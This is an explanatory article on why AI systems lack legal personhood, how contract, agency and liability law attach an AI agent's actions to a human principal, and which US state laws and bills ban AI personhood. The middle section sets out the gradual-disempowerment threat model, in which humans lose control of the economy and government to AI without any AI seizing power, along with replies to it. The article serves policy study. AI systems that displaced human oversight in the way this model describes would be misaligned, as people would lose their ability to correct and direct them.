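# Legal non-personhood of AI and mandatory human principals as a safeguard

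## What does it mean that an AI is not a legal person?

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but in nearly every country AI systems are not. When an AI system orders stock or hires a contractor, it therefore acts on behalf of someone else, and a human being or a human-controlled organisation has to be responsible for what it does.

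For most of the history of computing, the rule that an AI is not a legal person was mainly of academic interest, because programs did little that anyone could mistake for doing business. That has changed with AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, sell, sign up for services or take other actions with little human input. Some people now see the rule as a safeguard. They argue that as long as an AI cannot own property or make contracts for itself, humans will stay in charge of an economy in which AI does more and more of the work. Judging this argument requires knowing which legal capacities an AI lacks and what it can do without them.

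### Persons and things

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold none. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, trace this division back to Roman law and the early common law, and report that AI counts as an object in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. When an object such as a car or a dog hurts someone, courts look for a person to hold responsible, usually the maker or the owner, and if they find none, they treat the harm as an accident of nature.

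Legal persons are either natural persons, who are human beings, or juristic persons, such as companies. Juristic persons exist only because the law creates them, so a legislature can dissolve a company by statute, which it cannot do to a human being. Alexander and colleagues use the same point to correct a common misunderstanding about rivers. Where a country has given a river legal personhood, the person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water is still a thing. Similarly, software inside a company does not become a person just because the company is one.

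Personhood is also a bundle of separate rights and duties, and lawmakers can grant some without the rest. A company can own land and sue, but it cannot marry. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Forrest, a former US federal judge, describes American personhood as a changeable status with gradations, under which the law has denied rights to some humans while granting them to corporations. Alexander and colleagues, however, cite a New York judge's remark in a 2015 case about chimpanzees that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. The two views can be reconciled, because an entity either can or cannot hold rights at all, and lawmakers choose which rights to give those that can.

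The law distinguishes being a person from having legal capacity, which is the power to change one's own legal position, for example by making a binding contract. A child is a full natural person and can own a house, but has little legal capacity. Even so, DeMott points out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a minor can generally make contracts for somebody else. A sixteen-year-old shop assistant can commit the shop to a sale, even though she could back out of a purchase of her own.

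*Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021) reviews the grounds on which US judges have treated artificial entities as persons since 1809. The grounds are disparate, and in Banteka's reading they do not support personhood for AI. This is evidence about what judges can do with existing precedent, and legislatures have more freedom. Some US states have banned AI personhood outright, while other proposals would grant part of it to AI-run businesses. Consciousness is largely a separate matter, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they have feelings, though Forrest expects signs of sentience in AI to put pressure on the courts.

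### Property, contract and standing

An owner can use a thing, sell it, pledge it for a loan, keep others away from it and leave it to her heirs. Lawyers call the legal right to a thing title, as distinct from control, which is the practical power to decide what happens to it. The same person usually has both, but a thief has control without title, and an AI agent can lawfully have control without title too. If a shop gives an agent its card details and the password to its warehouse system, the agent will decide where money and goods go, while all of the money and goods still belong to the shop.

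An AI cannot receive title to property. Alexander and colleagues mention that people may one day want to leave an inheritance to a companion robot, but note that an object cannot inherit. Unless a court reads such a gift as meant for the company behind the machine, no one can receive it. Forrest recounts a real case from copyright law, in which Stephen Thaler tried to register an artwork with an AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused on the ground that an author must be human, and Thaler lost in court. The court based its decision on the wording of copyright law and did not rule on the general legal status of AI. Each right in the bundle of rights has its own statute, so an AI can fail to qualify under one without anyone ruling on the others.

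An AI can generally make a contract, but only for somebody else. The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* counts the District of Columbia and every state except New York as having adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that starts an action, or responds to one, without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew of the deal or looked at its terms. According to the drafters' official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

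Section 9 then determines whose contract it is. An electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, which is her "tool". The drafters admitted that this might seem obvious, but they wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it.

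The Act assumes a program that stays within preset instructions. According to its comments, however, software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to include it. Today's AI agents are clearly closer to that description than to a 1999 ordering system. A wider interpretation would bring them under the Act as electronic agents, but it would not make them persons, a term the Act defines separately and limits to individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities.

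The UN General Assembly adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), prepared by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), as a template for national statutes. It binds no one until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. According to UNCITRAL, an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny the attribution.

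Standing is the right to bring a claim before a court. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agent buys market data from a provider that never delivers. The agent may well be able to draft a claim for the data or a refund, but under present law the claimant has to be the start-up or its founder. Alexander and colleagues explain that the casks in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) had no standing, even though the case name makes them look like a party to the suit. Naming the goods is a device for deciding who gets them when their owner is absent or unknown.

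No one can sue the AI either. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* cites an American decision that dogs cannot be defendants because they are not persons, and software is in the same position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, restated the rule for English law in a July 2026 legal statement on harm from AI. According to Freshfields' summary, the Taskforce starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on persons. It concluded that existing English law can generally manage this without a new liability regime.

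### Why an AI agent is not an "agent"

The term "AI agent" is unfortunate because in law an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts with outsiders. For example, an employee who buys furniture for a shop is an agent. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, the agent and the principal must both be persons and agree to the arrangement, and the agent acts under the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty.

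DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes that a program cannot be a principal or an agent because it cannot hold rights or bear obligations. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) adds that software cannot consent to anything and that the usual means of discipline do not work on it. A human agent who exceeds her authority may lose her pay or have to honour the deal at her own expense, but a program has no pay or money of its own to lose.

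Treating an AI as a "mere tool" tends to leave its user more exposed to liability than if it were a human agent. A principal can often disown a deal if a human agent exceeded both her actual and apparent authority, but a person can't disown what her tool does on that ground. DeMott draws this contrast: an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", but when a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as if her fax machine had malfunctioned. In a similar case cited by Desai and Riedl, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

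Some scholars dispute the classification of AI systems as instruments rather than agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls it the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement describes programs as instruments only "at present" and cites a single article in support. Some of the scholars Kolt lists reply that agency law has always dealt with helpers who use their own discretion and sometimes stray from instructions, a description that fits modern AI agents better than simple machines. Powell goes further and would recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. The criticism of the instrument analogy is fair, but an agent must still be able to owe duties, so a lawmaker who wanted AI systems to be agents would have to make them persons to that extent or write a special exception. The change could also harm outsiders by giving users a new defence, that the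 AI exceeded its authority.

In discussions of AI, a "human principal" is the identified human on whose behalf an AI acts and who answers for it, directly or through an organisation. The word "principal" comes from agency law, but its use here does not imply that the AI is an agent in the legal sense.

### An order for 500 chairs

Suppose a woman runs a furniture shop as a sole proprietor and lets an AI agent handle the restocking. The agent compares suppliers, negotiates with one supplier's sales software and orders 500 chairs at $40 each. Nobody at either business reads the order. Under section 14, there is still a contract between the shopkeeper and the supplier. The Act's official comments describe almost the same case, in which a computer sends out a purchase order when stock runs low, and they treat the order and signature as the user's.

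She will own the chairs. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all US states, title normally passes to the buyer when the seller completes its part of the delivery. The AI picked the chairs and may go on to set their price and decide which branch gets them, but that control doesn't give it title. She also owes the supplier the $20,000. Neither the AI nor the firm that built it owes the supplier anything. If the agent bought badly, she might try to recover her losses from that firm, but Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms commonly do.

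If the chairs arrive broken, the buyer can reject them, or keep them and claim damages, provided she tells the supplier within a reasonable time. The AI might spot the cracks in a photograph and write the complaint, but only she can be the claimant.

The user also bears most of the consequences of the AI's mistakes. Suppose it orders 5,000 chairs instead of 500. Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if she had no chance to correct it, but it does not cover a user whose own agent makes the error. She must rely on the general law of mistake, which will help her mainly if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong.

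The supplier also faces a risk when an AI conceals whom it is buying for. Desai and Riedl explain that a human buyer who does this becomes a party to the contract herself, so the supplier can demand payment from her. An AI can't owe the money, so only the user is liable, and the supplier has to find her and prove that the order was hers.

If the shop is instead a company and the woman is its only owner, the company is the buyer, so it gets title to the chairs, owes the price and brings any claim. She is still the human principal, but she answers through an organisation. Companies usually have limited liability, which means that if the company cannot pay, its owners lose no more than they put in. Suppose the chairs are uninsured and burn before anyone has bought them, and the company has only the $5,000 she invested. The supplier can collect that $5,000 but must bear the other $15,000 itself,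 unless she gave a personal guarantee or a court finds that she abused the company form. As a sole trader, she would have owed the whole $20,000, and the supplier could have gone after her savings.

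## Why would this keep humans in charge, and what is the main objection?

The owner of the furniture shop ended up with the chairs, the debt and any claim against the supplier, although she never read the order. People who regard non-personhood as a safeguard expect the same pattern to hold across a whole economy. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI cannot legally own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to a human being or an organisation.
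2. An AI can make contracts only for somebody else, so it needs a human principal's permission to do business.
3. The human principal pays for the harm the AI does, and so has a reason to supervise it.
4. A human principal who dislikes what the AI is doing can withdraw the permission.

If all of this is right, AI systems could do most of the world's work while humans received the proceeds and made the final decisions. The first two steps largely describe existing law, although an organisation's wealth belongs to people only if people own the organisation. The other two are predictions about behaviour, which a court can't guarantee by making the shopkeeper pay for a bad order, because she may still not read the next one.

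The claim about earnings also assumes that the law names an owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes an economic case for giving an autonomous AI's property to a human-controlled "parent", even if lawmakers one day recognise entities that no human controls. Property without a clear owner attracts fraud, and it tends to lie idle because nobody can safely invest in it or borrow against it.

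### Who argues this way

Mark Brakel's main argument in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) is about liability. Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI, writes that under present law AI systems are tools and the companies that create them are "on the hook". If an AI could be a legal person, a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things went wrong. Brakel also doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI as punishment deters a human, and points out that an AI, unlike a company or a river, can be copied thousands of times overnight.

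The worry about a liability shield is reasonable, but companies already have a weaker version of that shield. Brakel compares the AI entity to a foreign subsidiary, and the supplier lost $15,000 on the burnt chairs because of ordinary limited liability. It is also somewhat unclear who should be liable. Brakel means the companies that build AI systems, whereas in contract law it is usually the user who pays. The builder can change how the system behaves and the user can see what it is doing in her shop, so the argument is strongest if liability reaches whichever of them could have prevented the harm.

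The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, fears corporations with no human behind them that lobby politicians and sue people. In remarks reported by The Christian Post, Harari asked what a country that refuses to recognise AI persons should do if the United States grants personhood to millions of AIs running new corporations. In a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood*, Josh Harlan warns that AI systems could quietly acquire rights to own property and make contracts until humans can no longer easily challenge them economically. Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control.

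All three are mainly arguing against personhood. It doesn't follow that withholding personhood is enough.

### The objection from gradual disempowerment

The main objection comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human participation in them. In their account, this loss can happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it, and without anyone repealing a law.

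Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions have served people reasonably well because institutions needed them. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, they have bargaining power whatever their formal rights. If AI comes to do the same work better or more cheaply, managers and ministers will be under pressure to use it, and those who refuse will fall behind those who adopt it. Institutions will then need people less, and people will lose bargaining power.

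The paper's other main claim is that these pressures reinforce each other. A company that has replaced its staff with AI can spend some of its profits on lobbying for laws that make further replacement easier, and on persuading the public that this is good. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are content. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but by then the same process may have weakened their political influence too.

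Formal rights can survive but lose their force. A warehouse worker may keep a statutory right to strike after AI has taken over the warehouse, but striking gives the worker no leverage if it doesn't disrupt operations. The right to vote holds up better because it doesn't depend on having a job. Even so, an election result has force only if officials and police carry it out. Human officials and police can refuse an unlawful order, but software built to obey might not.

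The nearest real example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to show what happens when a government does not depend on its citizens' labour. The paper says that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies show instead that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable and still give them little say. Oil does not always have this effect, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI resembles oil in this respect, the institutions a country has beforehand will matter a great deal. The paper recommends passing a tax on AI use early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their people.

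This mechanism works even if AI can't own property or make contracts in its own name. Suppose the shopkeeper checks every order while her rivals let their AI agents decide everything. If checking makes her slower and more expensive, she will lose customers until she stops checking or closes. Throughout this time she owns the stock, is liable for the orders and has the legal right to switch the AI off, but she can't afford to. The AI still legally needs her permission, but that requirement no longer restrains it much.

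### Owners who do not decide

Legal ownership and control were separate in large companies long before AI. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided ownership into interests in a business and powers over it, and observed that different people can hold each. A child who owns a business may have a large stake in it and almost no power over it. A year later Berle and Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), argued that the shareholders of large American companies were in much the same position. They owned the company in name, but each held too small a part to influence its managers. A favourite example was the telephone company AT&T, whose shares were spread among hundreds of thousands of people.

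Historians have since disputed how general this was. In their survey of the dispute, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) accept that ownership patterns have varied widely but conclude that the separation is still a fair starting point for thinking about American companies. That is enough to show that owners can lose day-to-day control of most of what they own without anyone breaking a rule, and that the arrangement can last for generations.

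But shareholders have done rather well out of the separation of ownership and control. They can sell their shares, sue directors who breach their duties, and vote to replace the board. An outsider who thinks a company is badly run can buy enough shares to dismiss its managers. Many economists never saw the separation as much of a problem. A later book chapter, also called *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, traces to the economist Irving Fisher the idea that a firm's single goal is to maximise its value, whatever its individual shareholders might otherwise prefer. Owners who want only money from a company lose little by letting somebody else run it.

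This reassurance carries over to AI only partly. An owner can still sell, but the buyer faces the same competition. Suing is harder because an AI owes no duties, so the owner has to sue a human director or a developer and show what that person did wrong. Dismissal is the most doubtful remedy, because if AI-run companies earn more, a shareholder who dismisses one AI manager will replace it with another. These powers press whoever runs a company to make money for its owners, but they give nobody a reason to return decisions to humans, and they don't help people who own no shares.

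### Would ownership be enough?

The most developed reply based on property is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Davidson describes as very rough notes. Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but denies that humans as a group would therefore become poor. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and AI then doubles output and eliminates human wages. If AIs are paid nothing, the human owners of capital receive all 200. If AIs do earn wages, Davidson adds, competition among easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

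Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AIs to own capital themselves, since a human can compete just as well by letting her AI make as much money as possible for her with no oversight. This is a good argument that earnings will belong to people, but it raises a problem for the safeguard as a whole, because the owner stays competitive by giving up the supervision that liability is supposed to encourage. The prospect of paying damages might outweigh the gain from skipping supervision, but that is an empirical question.

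Another problem is how the 200 is distributed. Someone who lived on wages and owned nothing now has no income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, make the same point about people who reach that stage with little saved, and sort the main proposals for sharing the gains. Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated among humans, but rejects the claim that everyone, including heads of state and of AI companies, would lose power even if AI systems reliably did what they were meant to do. Davidson guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals.

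Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "humans in charge" means. Ownership law gives real support to keeping some humans in charge, but it does very little to keep people in general in charge, because it protects a billionaire's property in the same way as a pensioner's and gives nothing to people without property.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that even the owners would be safe. Property rights already depend on a state that enforces them, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit complains that economists tend to assume the basic structure of society will survive AI that matches human abilities, and secure property is part of that structure.

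Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) cites the industrial revolution, when the landed class lost its dominance despite owning the land. Another common comparison is the British monarchy, in whose name officials still collect taxes that the King cannot spend as he likes. In both cases, people lost influence while keeping their land or title. Neither case is a close match for AI. Many landowners stayed rich, and the power they lost went to other humans. The English kings' loss of power was also conspicuous, since it followed a civil war and a revolution.

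Other critics point to politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special corporate form for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is correct as a description of the law, but it does not address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people would still have the vote but it might lose its force. Jedlička (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies threatened by a new technology have usually fought over it, and Jedlička expects serious conflict well before any quiet loss of human control is complete. Non-personhood might help in such a conflict, because it leaves opponents of an AI-run business with an owner to tax, sue or regulate.

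### What would test each step

The claim that an AI's earnings belong to people is weakest where no owner may be able to get at the assets, as with companies that have no members and cryptocurrency that only a program can move. Evidence about nominees, who lend their names to decisions that others make, is relevant to whether an AI really acts only by permission, because a nominee who approves everything satisfies the law without restraining anyone.

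Whether liability leads people to supervise an automated system depends on how they behave when they have to answer for it, so studies of human attention are as relevant as court judgments. The power to withdraw permission has a long historical record. Slave owners and heads of households legally owned businesses run by people with little or no legal capacity, and historians can study how often the owners took back control and what they lost by doing so.

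Kulveit and colleagues' objection could be correct even if all four steps held. Testing it requires evidence about people's influence, specifically how widely they own capital and whether governments that hardly need their citizens' work still do what those citizens want.

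## What do the existing bans on AI personhood forbid?

In most places, an AI lacks legal personhood because no court or legislature has granted it. Four US states rule it out by statute: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). These laws are short, and none has a rule about who or what may run a company.

### The four laws

Idaho's ban, reproduced in full in Justia's *Idaho Code § 5-346* (2023), is two sentences long. The first forbids granting personhood in the state to an AI, a nonhuman animal, an inanimate object or a part of the natural environment. It does not define personhood or name the officials it binds, though it most obviously binds courts, because the section is among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. The second sentence preserves the status of any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022.

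Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces that second sentence to a drafting mistake. The first version excluded "animals" and "inanimate objects" from personhood without qualification, which, read literally, covered human beings and arguably corporations. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, introduced a corrected bill within a week. The correction's cut-off date may matter one day, because on a natural reading it protects only the kinds of entity that existed in 2022. A corporation founded last year would be protected, but a new kind of entity designed for AI would not.

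Utah's law is the most thorough of the four. According to the text in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), no "governmental entity" may grant or recognise legal personhood for anything in eleven categories, including artificial intelligence, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include the courts, the Legislature, local councils and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or a person other than an individual, so Utah's courts cannot give an AI the legal status of a human being or a company.

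The definition still does not settle whether granting an AI one right out of the bundle, such as the right to hold a bank account, amounts to personhood. The ban on the Legislature is also weaker than it looks, because it is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law under Utah's constitution in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it did not consider the dispute suitable for a court to decide, so it did not rule on the constitutional arguments.

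North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed a definition. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines a "person" as an individual, an organisation or a public body, and excludes environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. An earlier draft contained a prohibition that covered corporations and governmental entities as well as AI, with a separate clause to protect those that already had legal status. The definition replaced that prohibition in March 2023, according to the committee record in North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to House Bill No. 1361* (2023).

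Tennessee's law likewise excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The bill as introduced would also have excluded machines from the definitions of "life" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person".

Judges use a definition of this kind to interpret other statutes. If another statute gives "any person" a right to sue, a Tennessee court cannot interpret the phrase to include software. But the definition does not prohibit any conduct, and the legislature could create a status for AI in a new act without repealing the definition. For this reason, Liebman does not count North Dakota's law as a ban.

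None of the four laws changed any AI's legal status, because no AI had been a legal person in any of these states. When a colleague asked Nichols whether nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, she replied that nobody there was seeking it and that the bill was "proactive".

### Companies that an AI runs

If the owner of the furniture company tells her AI agent to make every business decision and signs whatever it puts in front of her, the company is AI-run but remains a legal person in all four states. The second sentence of Idaho's ban protects that status. North Dakota's code counts a limited liability company (LLC) as an organisation, and therefore as a person. Tennessee's sponsors said in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) that corporations and firms may still be persons under their bill. Utah's list of things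 that cannot be persons does not include companies.

Registering a company run by AI, or hearing its claims in court, gives the AI no legal status of its own. Officials can therefore fully comply with a ban on treating AI as a person while an AI decides what the company buys and whom it hires. The same reasoning would apply to a company with no human owners, if company law allows one to exist.

Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations", meaning companies that AI operates. Their personhood does conflict with the ban's purpose, but a conflict with its text is hard to find. This gap between purpose and text is clearest in Tennessee, where the sponsors complained that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, then passed a definition that does not address who may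 be a chief executive.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's bill would go much further. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the twelve-section *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including by "rules-based logic". *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University, told the committee that spellcheckers and satellite navigation would meet this definition.

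*Nonsentience.* The bill declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It bars them from having any form of legal personhood and bars anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. This goes further than all four enacted laws, which address legal status but not consciousness.

*Marriage.* An AI cannot be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or of another AI, and any attempt at such a union is void. A spouse can often make medical and financial decisions for an incapacitated partner, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, wants to keep AIs from gaining that power.

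*Property.* An AI cannot own, control or hold title to property. Any assets it generates or manages belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". In the case of the 500 chairs, that could be either the firm that developed the agent or the shopkeeper who deployed it. A court would probably follow ordinary sales law and give her the chairs. The ambiguity would matter more if an AI earned money without acting for an obvious customer.

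The word "control" is also a problem, because an AI could still control a bank account in practice even if a statute does not recognise that control. Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* warns that the clause could void smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital assets under preset rules. This probably overstates the risk, since the clause denies a status to AI systems and does not cancel anyone's agreement, but the very broad definition of AI gives the warning some basis.

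*Company office.* No AI may serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a "similar role", and any such appointment is void. Unlike anything in the four enacted laws, this clause applies directly to AI-run companies. It would stop a company from naming an AI as its manager, but it would not clearly stop a human manager from approving everything an AI proposes, because the human would still hold the office.

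*Liability.* An AI cannot be liable for anything. The owner or user who directed or employed it is responsible for any harm it causes, whether or not it was working as intended. Developers and manufacturers are liable for defects, but not for a customer's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was faulty. Claggett told Evans that the bill would not hold companies responsible if their software was correct. But the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates an AI system, which covers developers. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, called the liability provisions an "existential risk" for developers.

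Owners would also have to keep "proper oversight" of any AI that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. The enacted laws impose no such duty. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone.

The bill also addresses the liability shield that worries Brakel. A claimant could hold a parent company or key stakeholder liable by proving that someone deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used a corporate structure to hide liability, or directly controlled the AI while using layers of companies to shield themselves. All three are hard to prove, and a parent that funded its subsidiary modestly and stayed out of its operations would usually avoid liability.

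Missouri legislators filed several similar bills under the title "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". The summary of Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* repeats Ohio's language on consciousness and marriage nearly word for word, and LegiList's *SB 1474* describes similar clauses on company office and property. Another version, SB 1012, reached a House committee on May 12, 2026, where the technology trade association NetChoice opposed it, objecting in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026) to an "untenable regulatory and liability regime". Industry opposition in both Ohio and Missouri has focused on liability and has hardly addressed whether an AI should be a person.

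### Bans on particular jobs

Lawmakers can also reserve particular jobs for humans without addressing AI's general legal status. A Delaware act that took effect on April 23, 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI-powered agents, from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or from using any of those titles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

This kind of rule is narrower than a ban on personhood but in one respect stronger. An AI cannot avoid it by acting through a company, because a company is not human either. The rule would also still exclude an AI that became a legal person, since the AI would still not be human. But the rule governs only who holds the licence. A licensed doctor can still rely on software, and the licensing rule alone does not determine how carefully she must check its advice. Ohio's clause on company office is the same sort of rule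 and has the same limit.

### How many states, and where the bills stand

In short, four states exclude AI from personhood by statute, two through a prohibition and two through a definition. Published counts range from two states to twelve because they measure different things. Liebman counts two statutes, Idaho's and Utah's, in a count that excludes North Dakota's and predates Tennessee's. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, counts nine states that had introduced or enacted a law by spring 2026. The essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* finds bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which passed them.

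| State | Measure | Recorded votes | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | Law since July 2022 | Liebman |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | House 85–5, Senate 47–0 | Law since April 2023 | North Dakota Legislative Assembly |
| Utah | HB 249 | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | Law since May 2024 | Liebman |
| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | Law since April 2026 | FastDemocracy |
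| Ohio | HB 469 | None | In House committee | See below |
| Missouri | HB 1746, SB 1012 and others | HB 1746: committee, 9–0 | Not enacted | See below |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | House 94–2 | Not enacted | See below |

Ohio's bill has had three hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, and Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* shows no committee vote. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends this month. In Missouri, according to ungovr's *Missouri*, the only AI provision to pass in the 2026 session was a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy. Oklahoma's bill went to the state Senate after a 94–2 vote in March, and LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after April 21.

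South Carolina and Washington considered bills that copied Utah's eleven categories. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, also mention a bill in Pennsylvania. Wisconsin has had a bill modeled on Ohio's. None of these states is among the four that have enacted laws. Kentucky's proposal is the newest. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. The legislature cannot act on the proposal until its session opens on January 5, 2027.

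Camuel is a Democrat, which is a change from Idaho and Utah, where Republicans voted 162–5 for the bills and Democrats voted 34–3 against them, by Liebman's count. The House votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee were so lopsided that members of both parties must have supported the bills.

### Why legislators want these laws

The first bills had little to do with AI, which was one item on a list of things to be denied personhood. Nichols told Idaho's Senate that the farming industry had raised the matter because it feared personhood for livestock. She also warned House colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights and a planned brothel staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, objected to environmentalists using personhood as a "weapon", at a time when campaigners wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river rights.

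Since 2025 the sponsors have talked mostly about AI, and especially about blame. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Cody Maynard said the bill would prevent people from using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability. Claggett wants courts to find "the human who transgressed" and not a machine that somebody hid behind. This concern with human accountability is close to Brakel's argument, and of the sponsors' reasons it best fits the idea of non-personhood as a safeguard. Other reasons fit less well. Tennessee's sponsors, for example, cited teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots, but a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status.

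### Should a statute say that AI is not conscious?

Rost objects mainly that these laws settle an open question and provide no way to revisit it. None has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it, and none requires a scientific review. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests renewal every ten years, or a mandatory review if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had materially changed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also calls the bills premature and adds that an early statute may set a precedent that is hard to undo.

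These criticisms apply fully to Ohio's and Missouri's bills but much less to the four enacted laws, which make no finding about consciousness. Legal personhood does not depend on consciousness, so a state can deny it to AI for reasons that would hold whatever scientists discover about AI consciousness. Rost also writes that the laws close the question "permanently", which is too strong because a majority can repeal them. Inertia is a better argument, since legislators rarely reconsider a law unless someone forces them to.

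Claggett replies on religious grounds that humans bear the image of God and machines do not, however capable they become, just as a donkey that learned to speak would still be a donkey. On that view, a scientific panel would have nothing to review. Mark Pody, who sponsored Tennessee's law in the Senate, likewise distinguished AI from "God-created life" and argued for drawing the line while the technology is young. New evidence is unlikely to persuade either of them, and neither gives secular voters much reason to agree.

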